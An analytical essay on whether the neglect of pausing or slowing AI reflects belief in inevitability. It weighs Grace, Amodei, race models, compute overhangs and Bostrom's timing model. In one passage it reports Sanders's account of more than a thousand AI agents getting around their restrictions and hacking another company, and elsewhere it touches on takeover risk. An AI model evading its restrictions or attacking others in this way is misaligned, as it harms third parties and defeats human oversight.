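The most detailed account of people setting aside the idea of slowing AI down comes from inside the AI safety community, the researchers and advocates who work on preventing AI disasters. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, reports that people who feared AI might kill everyone had mostly dismissed or ignored this option. Their usual first answer was "of course not", and then they avoided the topic. Grace found it odd that the same people had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but considered it delusional to try to get many people to hold back.

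Over several months, Grace collected the reasons they gave. The table lists the main ones with her answers, and also shows whether each reason amounts to claiming that slowing down is impossible.

| Reason for not trying to slow AI | Answer | A claim that it is impossible? |
|---|---|---|
| Less careful rivals would win the race | It may not be a race, if the winner is likely to die too | Yes, for one side acting alone |
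| The whole world would have to agree | People often hold back without a treaty, as most countries do on human cloning | Yes |
| Nobody could convince enough people of the danger | Many AI researchers already see some risk of extinction, and strangers are often worried too | Yes |
| Slowing a technology would be radical and unheard of | Societies slow valuable technologies all the time | Yes |
| It would buy only a few years | A few years allow more safety research, and politics can change in that time | Partly: delay is possible but pointless |
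| It would betray friends who work at AI companies | Many of them share the worry, and people outside the community could do it instead | No |
| Regulators do not understand AI | Slowing a field down takes less understanding than steering it well | No |
| Fast progress now may be safer | Plausible, but nobody has settled it | No |

About half of these reasons are inevitability claims of some kind. The others concern friendship, competence and whether delay would help, so even in this community, belief in inevitability only partly explains the neglect.

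Grace disputes the idea that technology can't be held back by listing valuable technologies that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year. She also doubts that economic incentives are as strong as people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. None of these technologies promised as much money or military power as AI does, so they are better evidence that technology in general can be held back than that AI can be.

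Her answer about rivals uses a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build a weapon. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. Building is then always the better choice, which is the arms race people have in mind. Now suppose that if anyone builds, both players lose everything with probability p.

- If the other player holds back, building gives an expected 9 − 20p, and holding back gives 0.
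- If the other player builds, building gives −1 − 10p, and holding back gives −10.

In Grace's example where p is 50 percent, each player does best by copying the other, so both would hold back if each trusted the other to do so. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these payoffs, the game takes this form for any p between 45 and 90 percent. Below that range it is an ordinary arms race, and Grace reports that the typical AI researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at only 5 to 10 percent.

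That result, which looks bad for her argument, depends on the game's assumption that extinction is no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the assurance game begins at about 8 percent. Grace says the numbers are made up. The people she was answering had mostly treated it as obvious that AI is an arms race, and she concludes only that this is far from obvious.

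Grace was unsure whether anyone should slow AI in the near term, and argued mainly that people should think about it. She warned that she had seen only her own part of the community and that Washington might be different. Her essay is good evidence of how some specialists reasoned before 2023, but provides little evidence of what officials were thinking.

### Four ways to lose an option

These critics describe at least four ways in which a belief in inevitability could remove restraint from debate. Each would leave different traces.

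When people call an option such as slowing down infeasible, they may leave it off the list of responses to a danger, and later readers choose among those that remain. Amodei's January essay, as Mowshowitz relates, lists four defenses against AI systems that get out of control: better training methods, research into how models work inside, monitoring, and coordination through industry and law, starting with transparency rules. Slowing down isn't among them, and near the end of the essay Amodei calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable.

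The best evidence that this happens in government would be successive drafts of a bill or strategy in which a pause was dropped after an early draft, with a note that it was unrealistic. None of these critics has produced such drafts. Amodei's essay is a weaker case because he openly rejects the option and explains why, which allowed Mowshowitz and others to argue back. The people Grace describes are a better example, since they mostly stopped thinking about the option before comparing it with anything.

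Experts may also keep quiet to stay credible. An adviser who privately favors a slowdown might expect colleagues to find the idea naive and recommend testing instead. Officials then hear no expert supporting a slowdown and conclude that no serious person does. Grace agrees with another writer that there seemed to be a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. People rarely write down the reactions they expect, but Grace quotes one who did, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He predicted that trying to slow research through regulation would fail, and would make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

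Showing that such fears changed what officials heard would take more evidence, such as anonymous surveys in which experts support restraint much more than they do under their own names, or later admissions from advisers that they held back. Mowshowitz guesses that Amodei held back in his January essay, which does not discuss building the capacity to slow down later. He takes the omission to mean "I cannot rhetorically be seen talking about that". Later in 2026 Amodei called for legal speed limits on AI. He may have been holding back in January, or he may have changed his mind as progress sped up. Experts can also have other reasons for not backing a pause. Mowshowitz himself thinks the 2023 open letter calling for one was a mistake, and said so at the time.

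Funding could have a slower effect. Funders who assume that capabilities will keep growing pay for research on living with more capable systems, so proposals for restraint stay undeveloped. Boine's account of the European Union's AI Act shows how much it matters to have a proposal ready. The first draft dealt with AI built for particular purposes, such as sorting job applications. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, negotiators had to write rules for general-purpose AI in a hurry. The AI safety community had been following these systems for years. Many of its members believed that more compute would reliably bring more capability and therefore more risk, so they suggested using training compute as the trigger for extra rules.

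The final law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Developers above that line must assess risks, test their models against attack, secure them and report incidents. They may still train models as large as they like, so the rule does not limit growth. But the example also complicates the critics' case, because a cap would need the same method of counting compute. Boine objects instead that the threshold misses smaller systems, such as companion chatbots for teenagers.

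To test the claim about money, researchers would need to compare the number of grants for work on restraint with the number for everything else, and find out why funders turned proposals down. Neither Boine nor Grace gives such figures. The closest evidence is the AI Now Institute's account of the National AI Research Resource, a public program that supporters first presented as a counterweight to the big AI companies. In 2024 the Biden administration recast it as a project for national competitiveness. This shows that officials tied public money to competitiveness, but not that a proposal for restraint lost funding as a result. By 2026, some researchers had also begun to fill the gap in work on restraint, publishing detailed designs for slowdowns based on how companies divide their compute.

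Finally, inevitability claims can shift responsibility from named people to "the technology". A chief executive who orders a larger training run and a minister who declines to regulate it have both made decisions. If both say that AI is coming whatever anyone does, the public has nobody to press for a different decision. Leonardi and Jackson say that companies in such stories "lose culpability" because they no longer appear to be the ones acting. The AI Now Institute similarly says that governments behave as though the race to build AGI had its own momentum.

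Of the four, this one has the best-documented rhetoric, since Leonardi and Jackson found executives telling the same story for years in speeches, interviews and letters to shareholders. But they did not measure whether audiences blame decision-makers less after hearing it, so their work doesn't show whether the story has that effect. It could work even if the speakers are sincere. Boine rejects the idea that AI companies only pretend to be building AGI to raise their value, and says that most of OpenAI's early staff joined because they believed in the goal.

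### Inferring the effect from the rhetoric

Critics of inevitability claims often document people saying that AI is inevitable and then assume that these statements had consequences. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that it is unclear how the ideas they study reach policymakers, and leave the question to future interviews. The AI Now Institute connects what companies say to what governments fail to do without showing that one led to the other.

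The critics could support their case with evidence from countries where such claims were less common, if there were any. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that the official AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable and disruptive. Comparing these countries therefore can't show what officials would have done without the belief. The four countries' policies also differed considerably, so the belief alone does not determine what a government does.

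Grace's evidence is stronger because it concerns what people did with their own time. The people she spoke to believed that AI might end humanity and had every reason to look for ways to prevent it. They told her that one reason they had not looked into slowing AI down was that it seemed hopeless, so she did not have to infer their reasons from a manifesto.

Even so, competition could explain what Grace saw. If rivals would carry on anyway, well-informed people would both call a slowdown hopeless and decline to work on one.

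## The case that the claims describe real competition

The best-known argument that rivals would carry on comes from Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who takes the dangers of AI seriously. Most of Amodei's January 2026 essay is a warning, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported it as one. Near the end, though, Amodei calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Amodei has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the argument for it doesn't depend on who makes it.

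### Amodei's argument

The argument takes up a single paragraph of the essay. With its steps numbered, it goes like this:

1. The formula for building powerful AI is very simple: the right data and enough computing power.
2. If one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast.
3. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going.
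4. AI has enormous economic and military value, and no meaningful way exists to enforce an agreement, so nobody could convince those countries to stop.
5. Therefore nobody can stop AI or slow it down much.

The simple formula for powerful AI explains why developers have rivals. Amodei thinks they need so little that such AI "can almost be said to emerge spontaneously" from data and computing power.

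Amodei argues that if one company stopped, its competitors would replace it, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would replace them. If those states stopped too, nobody would be left to carry on, so here he needs a different kind of reason, which is that nobody could get them to agree to stop or hold them to an agreement.

Amodei does allow for a "slight moderation" in the speed of AI development. He would deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and the equipment for making them, which would slow them down for a few years. Democracies could then "spend" this buffer on building AI more carefully while still finishing comfortably ahead, and a common legal framework would handle the race between their own companies. American policymakers have largely rejected even these measures, he says, because there are trillions of dollars a year to be made from AI. (Later in 2026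 he went further and asked for speed limits in law.)

This moderation may be more significant than it sounds. Amodei says in the same essay that powerful AI, which he describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could be only one or two years away. If it is two years away, and chip controls give the democracies a three-year lead, they could spend two of those years on caution. They would then reach powerful AI in four years instead of two, still a year ahead. The real lead may be much shorter. But if Amodei is right about chip controls, governments can influence how long the lead is, and therefore how much they can slow down without falling behind.

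### Whether technologies arrive on schedule

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argue more generally that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *The future of AI is already written*). They compare humanity to a stream that eventually reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They reason that each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding, and follows quickly once those exist.

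People who think the claims describe real competition mainly cite how often different people invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminum. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain that April. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* describes how the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases like these from 1420 to 1901. They found five men with a claim to be the sole inventor of the steamboat.

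These cases strongly support the claim that if one company stops, another will soon take its place. If Bell had given up on the telephone, the world would have had Gray's. When several people are working on the same problem, one who quits delays the result only until the next one finishes, which may be only weeks later.

But cases of simultaneous invention are weaker evidence that technologies arrive soon after they become possible. They show how close together in time the inventors were, but not how long the invention had already been possible. Two people can make the same discovery in the same month, decades after it first became possible. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out everything people could have invented but didn't.

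Drago's *Technocalvinism* lists examples of long gaps in the development or use of technology. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. The ancient Greeks built a primitive analog computer for tracking the heavens, and nobody built anything similarly complex until at least the fourteenth century. The recipe for Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years. Drago also complains that nothing could disprove Mechanize's thesis, because its founders can always say that a neglected technology must not have offered a decisive advantage.

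Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim when they discuss counterexamples. They say countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, and that human cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage. They claim only that people can't forgo technologies with "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". AI may well be such a technology, in which case we can learn little about it from the Aztecs' toys.

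They support the narrower claim with failed attempts at control. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. In both cases a government tried to keep a technology from people who wanted it and had not agreed to go without it, so these examples are weak evidence about what states could achieve by agreement. The failure of the British ban is also a reason to doubt the chip export controls that Amodei supports.

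The essay estimates that the delay for AI itself was about two years. Judging by Nvidia's revenue, enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That delay is very short in the history of technology but long for AI policy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that AI systems' time horizons have been doubling about every four months. At that rate, they would double six times in two years, going from one-hour tasks to 64-hour ones.

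People's choices can also make a technology arrive sooner. Drago points out that OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return, and that Google published the research behind today's language models when keeping it secret would have been more profitable. The Mechanize essay ends with an invitation for engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if people can change the timing.

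Barnett and colleagues accept this. They write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable" and that it may be possible to delay or regulate a technology. A pause is a delay, so their thesis counts against a permanent ban on AI but not against a pause. They oppose delay for a separate reason, because they expect full automation to be wonderful.

Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts a good deal of technological determinism but disagrees with Mechanize about what follows. Water runs downhill, but some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years, so even an inevitable outcome can be long delayed. How it comes about can also matter. Keller thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*,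 objects instead that humanity is not very coordinated now but could become more so, and a rule based on its past would not account for that change.

### A model of the race

A history of inventions can show that rivals exist, but not why a team that fears a disaster would hurry toward one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, explain this with a small mathematical model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It has three main variables:

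- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When µ is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.
- Safety effort, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team chooses its own.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

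Each team has a capability c and a level of precaution s. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety effort. In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose every team has the same safety effort, and one team cuts its effort by a small amount, ε.

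- The team's chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it, while losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The cut therefore gains it εse/µ.
- The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε. This costs it ε/n.

Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, they don't cut at all.

If µ and e both equal 1 and two teams start at a safety effort of 0.9, a cut of 0.01 gains a team 0.009 and loses it 0.005, so both make the cut. The gain shrinks as they keep cutting, because winning a more dangerous race is worth less. They stop at 0.5, where the chance of a disaster is 50 percent.

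The formulas also give the chance of a disaster with more teams, less enmity or more information. In this table, µ is 1 throughout.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

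More competing teams usually mean more danger. With five teams, each would win only a fifth of the time anyway, so it has less to lose by making its AI riskier. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Halving the enmity lowers the danger in every column, for two teams and for five. Information raises the danger, and the teams are always safest when they know nothing. A leading team that knows exactly how far ahead it is can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, and with two teams the lead is often small. This is a problem for disclosure rules, which could show companies how close their rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

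*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a simplified AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they had fallen behind. Players also took account of what their opponent had done before, so their attitude to risk did not fully explain their choices. The people who run AI companies may behave differently with more at stake, but the experiment shows that pressure similar to that in mathematical models also affects real people.

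In the 2013 model, somebody always builds the AI. Even a team with perfect safety effort stays in the race, so the model can show why racing is dangerous but not that stopping is impossible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets each country either pause completely or race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In that model, losing control of AI can be worse than losing to a rival, and if it is bad enough, self-interest alone can lead countries toward a moratorium.

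### When leaving an option out is reasonable

If the first three of Amodei's premises are true, a congressional aide drafting an AI bill would cut a clause that made American companies stop training new models while foreign companies continued, because it would only put someone else in the lead. Anthropic gave much the same reason in June 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). The company said a pause by one developer would be easier to arrange than a joint one but would mainly change who leads, and warned that a badly coordinated slowdown could make the world less safe if less cautious developers carried on.

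The race model gives a rough idea of how little one team can do alone. If both teams start at a safety effort of 0.5 and one raises its effort to 1, that team's chance of winning drops from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. The chance of a disaster drops only from 50 percent to about 44 percent, because the other team now usually wins and is no safer than before. The careful team's expected score falls by half, from 0.25 to 0.125.

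An official with room for only a few proposals can reasonably leave out a unilateral pause, since it has serious drawbacks and would achieve little. In Kingdon's terms, the option failed on technical feasibility and was not suppressed, provided that someone actually considered whether it would work. Critics who treat every bill without a unilateral pause as proof of exclusion are therefore mistaking some sensible decisions for exclusion.

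The aide should still check how far behind the rivals are, because a company that stops gains roughly as much time as its lead over the next one. Lowering the chance of a disaster by six percentage points is also worth something, even if a company would be reluctant to make that sacrifice alone.

### One actor stopping and everyone stopping

If both teams in the example raise their safety effort to 1, the chance of a disaster falls to zero. Each team still wins half the time, so its expected score doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. Competition puts a team that restrains itself alone at a serious disadvantage, but it also gives both teams a lot to gain from agreeing to do so.

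Each team would still be tempted to cheat. If its rival sticks to the agreement, a team does best by secretly lowering its safety effort to about 0.82. It then wins two times out of three, and its expected score rises from 0.5 to about 0.54. A reliable penalty of 0.05 would be enough to deter this. If µ is 0.5, which makes cutting corners more useful, cheating raises the score to about 0.66, and the penalty has to be more than three times as large. Nobody knows which values fit the real world, but the example shows that an agreement can hold even when cheating is possible, as long as cheating doesn't raise a team's expected score.

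Critics find a gap here in Amodei's argument. Only his fourth premise counts against an agreement that covers everyone, and he gives little support for it. He observes that there is no meaningful enforcement mechanism and says he can't see how anyone could convince authoritarian states to stop. The lack of a mechanism in January 2026 is weak evidence that nobody could build one, though it was a good reason not to rely on one that year.

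Others have made a stronger case that enforcement would fail. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic's June report, which argues that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, that what they require has many other uses, and that anyone who secretly continued during a pause "could inherit the lead". Earlier arms control regimes took decades to build, which Anthropic thinks is more time than the world has. Goldstein adds that no global pause could work without China, and doubts that China would join. Even with better inspections, a country that cheats for long enough may become too strong for the others to punish if AI gives it overwhelming power.

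These are reasons to expect an agreement to be difficult, and Anthropic and Goldstein both treat it as difficult rather than impossible. In the same report, Anthropic says the world would benefit from having the option to slow down or pause. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at MIRI have drafted an agreement under which the American and Chinese governments would lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research. Much of the proposal is about verification, because the parties would not trust each other. The proposal may still fail, but it is detailed enough that critics who call enforcement impossible can identify which part would not work.

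The danger of AI makes international cooperation more valuable, but it doesn't make other governments more willing to cooperate. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei, therefore goes too far when it argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers say, competition between great powers is "suicidally reckless" and international cooperation is the only acceptable response. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a more limited argument, that racing leaves researchers less time to work on safety at each level of capability. If so, competition does damage even before anyone loses control of an AI system, and governments have a reason to seek an agreement before they know whether they can get one.

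The first three premises therefore give the aide who cut the unilateral pause no reason to also cut money for research on inspections, an instruction to start talks with China, or a pause that takes effect only if other countries join.

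## The case that slowing down was considered and rejected on its merits

Concern about rivals is only one reason to leave a pause out of a bill. Some people would oppose a pause even if every company and country could stop together, because they expect it to do more harm than good. If legislators left a pause out for reasons like these, they made a decision rather than a nondecision.

A thought experiment helps to sort critics' arguments against a pause. Suppose every developer and government would stop if asked, and inspectors would catch anyone who cheated. Any objection that would still apply does not depend on AI progress being inevitable. The remaining objections are forms of the strategic or political claim, and are only as strong as that claim.

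### A lost lead

In the fall of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued against a strategy he called SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges in a long rebuttal, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), that Alexander still supports a global pause. The objection that careful developers would lose their lead would not apply to a global pause, because nobody would be left to overtake them.

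A company that pauses alone need not lose its lead for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop its research on new capabilities and start again if no one follows. Irving grants that this is harder than it sounds, since the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped build the 2013 race model, also finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, noting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that it needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current leader's advantage at a few months, so the pause would be short.

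### Computing power that piles up

Factories would keep making chips during a pause in AI training. Suppose the compute available for the largest training run triples every year. After a two-year pause, a developer could train a model with nine times the compute of its last one. This buildup of unused computing power is called a compute overhang. Without the pause, the developer would have trained a model in between with three times the compute, and people would have had a year to find out what was wrong with it. Bostrom warns that an overhang could lead to explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress. In an extreme case, he says, a pause might last until people could build dangerous models on consumer hardware.

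This objection contains a small inevitability claim, that chips will keep being made whatever the pause covers. If everyone would comply with a pause, governments could also pause chip production or data center construction. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, describes a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would pause data center construction. Leicht opposes the bill for a different reason, that it would crash the AI market.

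Even a pause that also covered chips would leave room for algorithms to improve, and algorithms are harder to track. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, notes that as they improve, any compute that escapes the restrictions becomes more potent. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, supports building the capacity for restraint but counts overhangs among its dangers. The overhang is therefore a strong objection to a pause on training alone, and a weaker one to a pause that also covers chips.

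### What to do with the time

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" then, asking "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own and could do little deception or hacking. Using them to study the dangers of advanced AI felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two to work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

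This argument concerns what a pause would achieve, so it applies just as well to a pause that everyone observes. Karnofsky (2023) disagreed with it in *We're not ready*, because he thought the models of the time could already teach researchers a huge amount about alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the disagreement wasn't simply between the industry and its critics. If Karnofsky was right, a pause in 2023 would have improved safety less than one in 2026, but it would still have been of some use.

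Senator Bernie Sanders faced the same question in September 2026. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) recounted how more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents had got around their restrictions and hacked another company. It quoted AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents and called for an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Patel objected that pausing right now "would increase the risk of AI takeover" and asked, "Pause to do what?" According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel would support a pause to make sure that the AI systems about to accelerate AI research are well monitored, aligned and able to align their successors.

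Sanders's statement gives many reasons to stop but no program of work for the pause. His ban does not need one if the goal is that nobody ever builds superintelligence, because stopping is then the result he wants. Patel's question is a good one to ask about a temporary pause.

Several people have answered it, in different ways:

- **Security and alignment.** The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano would hold back new algorithms until companies are ready on both counts, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, relates. Christiano worries that a company which builds very powerful AI first, and only then delays using it, may have it stolen.
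- **Reassigned staff.** Irving would have the company that pauses move its capability researchers to alignment and products.
- **Diplomacy.** Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

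Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Ege Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, and in Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI research done by AI will lead to runaway progress within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance above 50 percent, expects people to lose control unless the companies slow down substantially. Erdil is one of the Mechanize founders who wrote that the future of AI is already written, but his objection that a pause is too early is a different one, which more evidence could overturn.

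### The cost of waiting

Bostrom has made the most detailed case against long delays. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone, the average person can expect 1,400 × (1 − x) more years, which is more than 40 for any x below about 97 percent.

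This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety work keeps lowering the risk. Roughly, his answer is to wait as long as another year reduces the chance of disaster by more than the chance that someone dies that year and misses a launch that would have gone well. The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the chance of disaster today, r is the rate at which safety work lowers it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the logarithm is negative, the best time is now. The formula gives these waits:

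| Chance of disaster today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the best wait before launching AI is usually short if safety work is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. For example, if the AI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and that risk falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately.

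Most people would hesitate to accept that conclusion. It follows from counting only the years of life of people alive today. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not argue that this is the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered. His 2003 paper showed that very long delays can be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they lower the risk of extinction.

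In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's model implies that older people would gain the most from an early launch, but Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

Bostrom is also less opposed to pausing than a reader might think from the paper's headline numbers. In a more elaborate version of his model, safety work speeds up once AI with human-level abilities exists, because researchers can then study the real system. The best strategy in that version is often to get there quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom says competition may make the arrival date hard to change, which sounds like an inevitability claim, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. He also solves a version in which a decision-maker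 can choose the date freely, and in many cases the best launch date is still earlier than the default. He doesn't present this result as a policy, since a badly designed pause could have effects that the model leaves out.

It is odd to argue that delaying AI would do harm while also claiming that AI progress is inevitable. A pause can lead to deaths by delaying AI only if AI can be delayed.

### A pause that never ends

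A related fear is that a pause would become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 forum post, warned that an indefinite pause, like other ideas that then seemed absurd, might become mainstream as AI advanced. It listed the benefits, including more time for safety research and policy, but concluded that such a pause would probably do more harm than good.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, gives an economic reason. On this pseudonymous author's account, rapid progress depends on a surge of investment, which would be hard to restart once a pause had broken its momentum. This fear sits awkwardly with the one about overhangs. Chips pile up during a pause only if somebody goes on paying for them, so a pause that frightened off investors would leave a much smaller stock.

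Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk that AI development would never restart after a pause is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who objects to being put out in case they can never get warm again. The objection that a pause might be permanent also assumes that AI progress can be stopped. Someone who believes nobody can stop AI could consistently hold that a pause would end it in one country while others carried on, but not that a pause might end it everywhere for good.

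Each of the five objections leaves some form of restraint open:

| Objection | Does it survive if everyone can stop together? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developers lose their lead | No | A joint pause, or a short one by a developer that is ahead |
| Computing power piles up | Partly | A pause that covers chips as well as training |
| Nobody has a plan for the time | Yes | A pause with a program of work, or a permanent ban |
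| Waiting costs lives and wealth | Yes, and it requires that delay be possible | A short pause before the most capable systems go into use |
| A pause might never end | Yes, and it requires that AI be stoppable | A pause that is easy to lift |

Someone could therefore reject an immediate general pause without believing that AI progress is inevitable. Ignoring restraint altogether is harder to justify on these grounds. Carlsmith says that people who admit AI might destroy humanity but oppose any restraint are in effect saying "our plan is to die" if survival requires slowing down.

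### Telling rejection from exclusion

When people reject an option on its merits, they usually leave a record of their reasons, their cost estimates, and who opposed it, so others can argue with them, whereas when they exclude an option from debate, they ignore it or dismiss it in a few words.

There is a good deal of evidence that the pause was considered and rejected on its merits. Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) covered critics of the open letter within days of its publication. Bender accused the letter of "unhinged A.I. hype" and wanted policymakers to look at how people use technology to concentrate power. Jürgen Geuter, a German technology critic, thought its signatories had read too much science fiction. Neither argued that AI was unstoppable. Londoño's *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (August 2026), published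 by the libertarian Cato Institute, called a pause the wrong solution.

Supporters of restraint have published estimates too, and opponents could use some of them to argue against slowing down. Lifland calculates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months.

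Other cases mix judgments on the merits with other reasons. Leicht calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics", but only "bad policy" is a judgment on the merits. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and gives three reasons in one sentence: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. Only the first is about rivals. Bundling reasons like this makes it hard to tell which ones matter to the speaker.

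One way to test whether someone rejected slowing down on its merits is to see whether their position changes when the facts do. Amodei said that extra time was of little use while models were weak, and once they were strong he supported slowing down, though still not a pause. That suggests he believed his earlier argument. It is weaker evidence about anyone else, and a reason he published in 2026 can't show what legislators were thinking in 2023.

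The main difficulty for this position is that Bostrom, Carlsmith, Patel and Londoño do not write laws. Their arguments explain why legislation does not include a pause only if lawmakers found them persuasive. Better evidence would be a committee report, or a government study that estimated what a pause would cost and what it might prevent.

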